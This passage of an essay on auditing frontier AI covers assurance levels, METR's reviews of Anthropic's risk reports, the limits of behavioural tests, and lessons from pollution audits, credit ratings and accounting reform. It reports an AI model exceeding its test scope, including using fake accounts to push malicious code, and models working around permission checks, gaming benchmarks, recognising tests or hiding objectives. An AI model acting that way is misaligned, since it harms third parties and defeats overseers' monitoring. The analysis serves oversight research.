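Publication is the last step. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the October terms. Anthropic can still require redactions, but METR has the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

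### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean that somebody spent a week reading a company's report or a year in its offices. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such cases.

| Level | What it requires | What it can support | Possible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Some non-public access, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly claims about a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice |
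| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Claims about risk across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a fuller check of systems, processes and risks | Company-wide claims, with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Claims that an outsider can believe without trusting the company | No |

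Anthropic has stated that its model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At AAL-1, an auditor might check the calculation using figures from Anthropic. At AAL-2, the auditor might read a sample of the logs and interview the people who run the monitoring. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that nobody had removed the worst cases from the logs before handing them over.

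Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Even if every developer adopted it, the audits would still depend heavily on companies telling the truth. They would be better than no audits, since most companies would rather not lie to an auditor in writing, but they would offer little protection against a company willing to do so.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

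METR's October 2026 review shows that even a modest check can be useful. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The report covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web.

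Anthropic builds its case from eight main claims. One is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Another is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is widespread in their behaviour and unknown to Anthropic. Others concern safeguards, which Anthropic claims would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

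The claim about unknown misalignment rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic thinks two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they make it "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence would look this reassuring for 30% of misaligned models and all aligned ones. Four independent lines would reduce that chance to about 0.1%. If all four share a weakness, such as relying on how models behave when people are watching, they could count as only one line, which would reduce it to about 3%.

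Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the review for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

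Someone reading only Anthropic's public report would have seen none of this. They would have learned that the risk was low, and might have assumed it would stay low as long as the safeguards stayed in place. METR's reasoning, however, implies that the rating should expire as models improve. A month later, another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The main reason for thinking the models safe was therefore becoming weaker and harder to check.

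The remark about monitoring is also useful because METR told readers whether the redacted examples would make them more or less worried, without revealing the examples. Readers of a redacted report normally have to guess this.

The review also had limits. METR took Anthropic's account of the facts largely on trust, and could not have noticed a problem that the company had also left out of the internal version. The review covered only the risk report's section on misalignment, so it was not an approval of the whole report. The disclosure about contractors' chats, for example, was in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

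### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic's models scored too close to the top of most of its autonomy tests for the tests to reveal much. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a no.

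METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. For the March sabotage report, METR (2026) also based some of its confidence on several weeks of public use without a major incident.

Public use provides good evidence about a model, but it comes too late to justify the decision to release it. There is no such evidence for a model like Model 2, since only the developer's staff use it and only the developer sees what goes wrong. An auditor of such a model would have to rely more on tests and internal logs.

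### What tests of behaviour can miss

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was normal for AISI's tests at the time, and ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

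With a rate of nine in 43, a tester who did only five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even 43 clean runs would have been weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% (the usual 95% upper limit, assuming independent runs). A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear in 43 runs, but it would occur about 1,000 times in a million uses.

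Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it is tested. A model's ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report because it may be more common than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they recognised that they were being watched. Test scores can't show which explanation is right, since they would be good in either case. An auditor would need to make the tests more realistic, read the models' reasoning or compare their behaviour with logs of real work.

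A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the four earlier incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A person who believes they are playing a computer game will do things they would never do in real life, and a model might too. The break-ins are therefore a less clear guide to how the model acts in ordinary use, though this doesn't excuse them.

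Results also depend on the tools and budget that testers give a model. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 2% of attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, and the tester may conclude that the model can't do the task. A tester who makes 100 attempts and can recognise success has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. A well-funded attacker might also add specialist software that the auditor never tried. So one success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not get the model to do it. Auditors who report that a model failed should therefore state how much they spent and what tools they used.

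Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Companies also do not make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify.

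Anthropic's eight claims are at least structured, but it is hard to imagine what an auditor could find that would prove "somewhat likely to be mitigated" false. Cotra's argument also points to a drawback of embedding evaluators in companies. The public gets an expert verdict sooner, but other researchers can't see the evidence and use it to develop better methods. The METR team at Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing as much as possible about its testing methods, even where it has to withhold the results.

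### Can tests of behaviour verify safety at all?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour alone cannot verify some safety claims. Their examples are the absence of hidden objectives, resistance to loss of human control, and firm upper limits on catastrophic capabilities. A model that concealed a hidden objective whenever it was tested would produce the same test record as a model without one, so an auditor couldn't use the record to tell them apart.

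One study calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. The study also examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access that each one's evidence implicitly assumes with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. It calls any shortfall the audit gap. The levels of access run from observing a model's behaviour, through reading documents and inspecting the model's internal workings, to working inside the company on behalf of a state.

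California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act did badly on this measure because checking its claims about catastrophic capabilities requires access that independent verifiers don't have. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework did best of the main cases, largely because many of its claims are narrow enough to test.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for checking things like demographic bias, robustness to specified problems and whether a model has a particular capability. They object to using the same tests for the most dangerous possibilities.

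The argument is correct for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but real models may not be that good at it. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, then sees no sign of one in 500 independent test runs. If a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 1% of runs, the suspicion should fall to less than 0.1%. If it would do so in only one run in 10,000, the suspicion should fall only to about 9.6%. If it would never do so, the tests provide no evidence about whether the objective exists. The strength of behavioural evidence therefore depends on how well a model could conceal a hidden objective.

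Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on its claim about covert capabilities, and it makes sense that METR gave most weight to the models' limited abilities. "Cannot verify" is too strong for a fairly clumsy model, but it becomes more accurate with each generation that gets better at recognising tests. An auditor has to judge that ability partly from tests the model might recognise.

Seth and Sankarapu would supplement the tests with evidence from inside the model. One method is the linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to detect, for instance, when the model is being deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A second method is to change the internal numbers during a task and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A third is to compare the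 model's internals before and after training.

Those figures are impressive, but when deception is rare, most alarms will be false. If 100 out of a million responses are deceptive, the probe will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Roughly 99% of the flagged responses will then be honest, and somebody has to review them all. A probe trained on known examples of deception also may not recognise an unfamiliar kind. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose legal limits on how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and a pilot within existing voluntary arrangements.

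Their account of evaluators' access is already a little out of date. They measured what evaluators routinely got in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements, and METR now has people working inside Anthropic. But better access to documents, staff and logs mostly helps an auditor judge the company. Reading a model's objectives from its internal numbers would remain difficult even with complete access.

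### Checking without seeing the secrets

Technology may resolve some of the conflict between secrecy and checking. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off area of a processor designed to stop even the computer's owner from seeing or altering what happens inside it. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues proposed using one for "attestable audits" and built a prototype.

The developer sends its encrypted model to the sealed area, and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions. A program that both sides have inspected runs the test there and releases only the score. The chip also produces a signed statement containing a digital fingerprint of the model, the test and the program. Anyone can check the signature, and customers could later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that passed.

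The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the model's weights, so neither has to trust the other. This would solve a problem for MLCommons, whose hidden prompts currently reach any company that runs its own model during the AILuminate test. It would also stop a developer from submitting an unusually cautious version of a model and selling a different one.

The method is still far from able to handle a full frontier audit. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model far less capable than the frontier models of 2026. A serious test of hacking skills might involve many copies of a model using outside tools for days, and that is much harder to run inside a sealed environment than a list of questions. Any update to the model also changes its fingerprint, so a developer that updates weekly would need a new test each week.

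Physical security is another weakness. Researchers have broken the protections of several such chips by tampering with the hardware, and a developer that runs its own data centre has plenty of opportunity to do the same. A signed score is also only as informative as the test that produced it. If a model behaves well only because it detects the benchmark, the chip will still certify the result.

Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund research of this kind, since AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't possible without better tools. For now, auditors checking whether a company has shown them everything have to rely mainly on interviews, cross-checks between records, and staff who are willing to speak up.

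## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a problem also has to be willing to report it, and doing so can lose the audit firm money. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from one client and expects to keep that client for another five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the firm about $2 million in expected profit. The firm therefore has a reason to soften the report even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions next year's contract.

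In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An evaluator of frontier AI might charge nothing and still have a reason to please the developer, because it needs access to unreleased models to do its work. The best evidence on how much such incentives matter comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they hired and paid. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

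The safeguards didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken them all. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They made four changes at about half of the plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's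 readings matched the repeats, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The other plants kept the old system, but near the end of the study the researchers repeated some readings there too, without warning the auditors. The table gives the share of readings for airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor inventing a figure would probably choose one in this range, because it passes without looking too good.

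| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the particle limit, but repeat readings found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

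Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

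Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. One clue is that reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began, although the researchers didn't randomise the timing. Another is that auditors under the old system became more accurate after someone repeated readings at one of their plants.

The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor can collect higher pay without doing any extra work if nobody repeats the readings. Even with repeat readings, auditors have a reason to build a reputation for leniency as long as plants hire them. In the example where honesty costs the firm $2 million, if somebody rechecks 20% of audits and always detects a false one, the firm would have to lose more than $10 million when caught for honesty to be more profitable. Random assignment removes most of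 the $2 million, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price.

A pollution reading has a right answer that a second technician can check a week later. Some AI test results can be checked the same way, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. But a judgement that a model probably has no hidden objective can't be checked this way, and paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with each other might only teach them to give the conventional answer.

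### What went wrong with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the companies that sell the debt usually pay for the rating. In the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), the chairman of a US Senate investigation compared this to one team in a competition paying the referee's salary. Between 2002 and 2007, the three largest agencies doubled their yearly revenue to more than $6 billion, mostly by rating complex products such as bundles of mortgages. The agencies gave their highest grade, AAA, to securities built from risky "subprime" mortgages in 2006, and by 2010 they had downgraded 93% of those securities to junk.

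Issuers could get a rating that was too high in two ways. They could ask several honest agencies and publish only the best result, which economists call rating shopping, like the developer that hires several auditors and publishes one pass. Or the agencies could lower their standards to win business, which *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) calls catering.

One study examined collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debts divided into slices of different risk. About 85% of the AAA money rated by either Moody's or S&P was rated by both, so issuers mostly weren't hiding a second rating. Slices with two ratings defaulted more often than slices with one, even though investors had accepted lower returns on them, presumably because they thought them safer.

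Griffin and colleagues compared the agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. When Moody's model would have allowed a 10% larger AAA slice than S&P's, S&P approved a slice about 7% larger than its own model supported. Moody's made the same kind of adjustment when S&P was more lenient, but only half as large. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, which they shouldn't have if the agencies had good reasons for them. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, a separate analysis of 916 CDOs, found that an agency's model was more accurate than the ratings it gave.

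A second AAA rating added little assurance because the rating agencies weren't independent. The same could be true of two AI evaluators that compete for business from the same developers, even if each has its own tests.

Other evidence also points to ratings shopping. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that slices with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, though more than 80% had two or three. For ordinary company bonds, *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that issuers tended to use agencies biased in their favour and often delayed worse ratings until after the sale. Investors in these bonds partly recognised this and demanded higher interest.

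Bad incentives were only part of the problem. The agencies also had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform, and their models underestimated how many borrowers might default at the same time. But commercial pressure affected the models too. One S&P analyst complained in an email that a new version could have come out months earlier "if we didn't have to massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers" (Alt-A loans are a grade above subprime) to protect market share. A former Moody's manager told investigators about turning down one especially doubtful deal, for which the banker then got the two AAA ratings with another agency's help.

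### Does it matter who pays?

The evidence for changing who pays, an obvious reform, is weaker than one might expect. S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P's switch, after which S&P's rose to match them. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and occurred only for bonds where S&P had more to gain or the issuer had a stronger desire for a better rating.

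But ratings can be higher without being less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after issuers began paying them. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) points out that investors can be biased too, since a client who already owns a bond may prefer a flattering rating to an accurate one.

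Issuers had been paying the rating agencies for more than 30 years before the crash, so payment alone can't explain it. Investment banks that regularly brought large, complicated deals had much more power over the agencies than a company that occasionally issued a bond. Frontier AI looks more like the market for CDOs than the market for corporate bonds, since it has a handful of important clients and a product that outsiders struggle to understand.

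### Audit reform after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of listed companies under a new private nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit these companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. The act also restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and it requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted companies to change their whole audit firm periodically, but Congress didn't require it.

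Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the reform shows what inspection can do without changing who pays. PCAOB inspectors review a selection of audits. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, the board publishes the flaws it finds with the auditor's name but not the client's. It gives the audit firm a year to fix wider problems, such as a culture that puts profit ahead of quality, before making them public.

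Before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began inspecting auditors, accounting firms reviewed one another. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* tested whether either kind of review distinguished good auditors from bad ones, using measures such as how often clients later had to correct their accounts. It found that the board's reports did, but found no evidence that the firms' reviews of one another did. This is a reason for concern about relying on AI evaluators to keep one another honest.

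Inspection also seems to change what auditors do. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Defond and Lennox, 2017) found that audit firms gave more clients bad reports on their internal controls (a company's own checks against error and fraud) after inspectors criticised the firms' audits of such controls. *Public Audit Oversight* found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once the new regime applied to them. That is close to a direct measure of credibility, because investors were changing their minds more in response to the same kind of statement.

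Inspectors can also make auditors too cautious. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* examined banks' estimates of how much money to set aside for bad loans. The more inspectors criticised audits of these estimates, the more conservative and less accurate the estimates became. An AI auditor that fears criticism only for missing dangers might similarly call every model risky, leaving outsiders unable to tell which ones to worry about.

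Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*. A large majority believed that auditors often changed their procedures in response to feedback. The inspectors were judging the value of their own work, but Hanlon and Shroff also conclude that other studies, on balance, favour inspection. They warn that regulators who hope for a better job in the private sector may be less effective.

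### How independent are AI evaluators?

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from two research and advocacy groups, uses "third-party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the company. Unlike standards writers, it calls reviewers with a contract "second-party". By this definition, some of the best-known outside checks on AI aren't third-party. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, works under terms agreed with the company, so it would probably count as second-party. The terms matter more than the label, but readers can't tell what the terms are from the word "independent" alone.

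Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK sell some kind of AI assurance, about 80 of them specialists. Probably very few could judge whether a frontier model can help design a pathogen or is hiding its abilities. If an evaluator works with four developers and one cuts it off, it loses a quarter of its access to the models it studies. But the shortage of qualified evaluators also gives them some power, because a developer that dropped METR would struggle to replace it and would face awkward questions.

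Developers also want to hire the same few people. An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer next year, perhaps for several times the salary, has a reason not to annoy it. Hiring evaluators from developers can be useful, because former employees know where a developer keeps records that could embarrass it. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed would reduce the conflict of interest. It would also make evaluators harder to recruit, and some excellent candidates might go straight to the developers.

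Free access to models is a kind of payment. If an evaluator with a $10 million budget uses $3 million worth of a developer's computing in a year for free, losing that access would hurt it about as much as losing a large donor. Early access is worth even more, because nobody can buy it and it lets an evaluator publish results months before anyone else. Evaluators should therefore disclose the value of free access alongside the donations they receive.

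Confidentiality terms in contracts can hide these relationships from readers. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test models. OpenAI funded the test and had secret access to the questions and many of the answers. Epoch's contract at first stopped it from telling the public about the funding. Even if OpenAI never trained a model on the problems, it could have used the scores to choose between versions of a model, which would inflate the final score.

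A developer's veto over what an auditor publishes damages the audit's credibility more than a fee from the developer does. METR's October terms with Anthropic are an improvement because they removed the veto, but Anthropic still decides whether to invite METR back.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers could pay contributions set by a formula into a common fund, which an independent board would spend on audits. No developer could then punish an auditor by withholding its fee. Good audits cost more, and the fee in the Gujarat experiment was almost twice the market price. If a thorough AI audit cost $10 million a year per developer, a fund covering five developers would need $50 million a year, more than 16 times the Frontier Model Forum's recent yearly revenue. The contributions would also have to be compulsory or fixed for several years, because developers who disliked the results could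 otherwise cut the budget together.

A pool works better if someone other than the developer also picks the auditor. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study this for credit ratings. In its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, the SEC asked whether a public or private utility, or a self-regulatory organisation, could assign agencies to rate complex products. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, identified seven alternative ways to pay the agencies, none of which had been put into practice. The SEC's report of December 2012 proposed a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that staff wanted more research before deciding. Even the financial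 crisis did not get the idea adopted quickly, so frontier developers can probably resist it for a while too.

Random assignment also has practical drawbacks. With three qualified evaluators, a draw could easily assign a cybersecurity specialist to a biology test. Each year a new evaluator would have to learn how the developer keeps its records, and more outsiders would see the developer's secrets. A better version for AI would keep one main evaluator for several years and randomly assign a second to repeat a fifth of the main evaluator's tests. The second evaluator would need nearly the same access, so the developer would have to prepare for two teams.

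Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors already had licences. The threat to withdraw a licence works only if somebody carries it out, and in a tiny field, withdrawing licences could leave nobody to do the audits. Accounting has this problem even with far more auditors. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of dominant firms from five to four, so regulators would think hard before closing another.

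Auditors might also be more careful if people harmed by bad audits could sue them. A hedge fund sued over a CDO that collapsed within months of its AAA ratings, but the two rating agencies left the case because the law at the time didn't allow such suits, even over reckless ratings. Levin wanted Congress to change that. Certifiers can be held liable too; French courts, for example, ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate women who had received faulty breast implants.

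AI could cause far more damage than any evaluator could pay for. An evaluator with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million, whether its mistake contributes to $100 million of damage or $10 billion. Insurance might cover more, but small nonprofits could struggle to afford it, and auditors afraid of being sued would hedge so heavily that their reports would be useless. It would be better to hold auditors liable for lying, or for claiming to have run tests they didn't run, but not for honest judgements that turn out to be wrong.

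Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board, a permanent body that would keep revising how auditors work, because fixed standards quickly go out of date. A test of ChatGPT as a chatbot would have missed programs such as AutoGPT, which in early 2023 began linking copies of a model together to carry out plans with many steps. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, if someone releases a better tool the model can use to design biological molecules.

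Under the proposal, the board would cover the development process and the company's safety culture as well as the finished model. For example, before training a model, a developer could write down what it expects the model to be able to do, and auditors could later treat an unexpected ability as a warning. This would take little effort, and the prediction would be hard to fake if an outsider kept a dated copy.

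If a board can change its rules quickly, lobbyists can get them changed quickly too. Manheim and colleagues recognise the danger of capture and want continuing involvement from the public and others whom AI affects. But developers can afford to send far more people, as they have on the standards committees. A standards board also doesn't by itself change who hires the auditor. It would help most if it could inspect audits as the PCAOB does, which is closer to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want.

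The last option is to turn AI auditing into a profession, with training, exams and a code of conduct. An auditor who could lose their career for signing a false report would find it easier to refuse a client who wanted one. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They didn't agree on which activities count as AI assurance or who should accredit the people doing it, and they warned that certification is "not a silver bullet". Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms.

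An exam written today could easily cover methods that are obsolete by the time the first candidates pass, and it might exclude talented researchers who don't want to spend months on a certificate. Professional status also wouldn't remove the need for inspectors, since American accountants had exams, licences and a code of ethics long before the Enron accounting scandal.

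## What happens when a developer breaks a commitment

An auditor who finds that a developer has broken a commitment can usually only report it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology tells Rubio-Licht (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Penalties are one of those tools, and for most AI safety commitments they are small or don't exist.

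### Promises that their maker can rewrite

A promise is useful evidence only if it changes what a company does when keeping it gets expensive. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if its safeguards aren't ready, and a pause would cost $1 billion. If breaking the promise would cost it $3 billion in lost trust, it will pause. But if it can rewrite its policy a month before the pause would be due, explain the change well and lose only $300 million, it will do that instead, and outsiders who relied on the promise will have been wrong to. The promise would still hold for pauses that cost less than $300 million, but not for the more expensive ones, which people care about most.

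Banning revisions would be foolish, because nobody knew in 2023 how to test the models of 2026, and companies can only discover some problems with a commitment by trying to keep it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for comprehensive tests every three months. In 2024 the company changed this to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of more thorough work.

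Outsiders should be more willing to accept a revision if the company can show what it learned, and if someone with no stake in the business had to agree to it. New knowledge should sometimes show that a rule was too loose, so if nearly all of a company's revisions relax its commitments, new knowledge is probably not the only reason for them.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outsider has to agree. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic lists three more versions by 26 May. The company publishes the old versions and marks what it changed,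 so revisions are easy to spot.

### The record on the 2023 and 2024 commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights. Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

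The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had only had five months.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%, which is odd because a reward scheme only works if people know about it. Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, but several companies got full marks because they didn't make such models. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

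These scores measure what companies disclosed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to disclose anything, so a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public safety information with the government.

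The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the rest. Membership may have helped, but the Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, and its members can afford staff to write the documents that earn points.

Vague wording made some of the promises almost impossible to break. For example, Meta got the point for the commitment to "protecting children" by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report after six months on what they have done.

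The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

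Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and said it would finish within three months. In May 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises, pointed out that xAI had missed this date too. xAI published the final version in August. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still didn't have one a year after the deadline, and they seem to have faced few consequences.

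### The Dumfries House Principles

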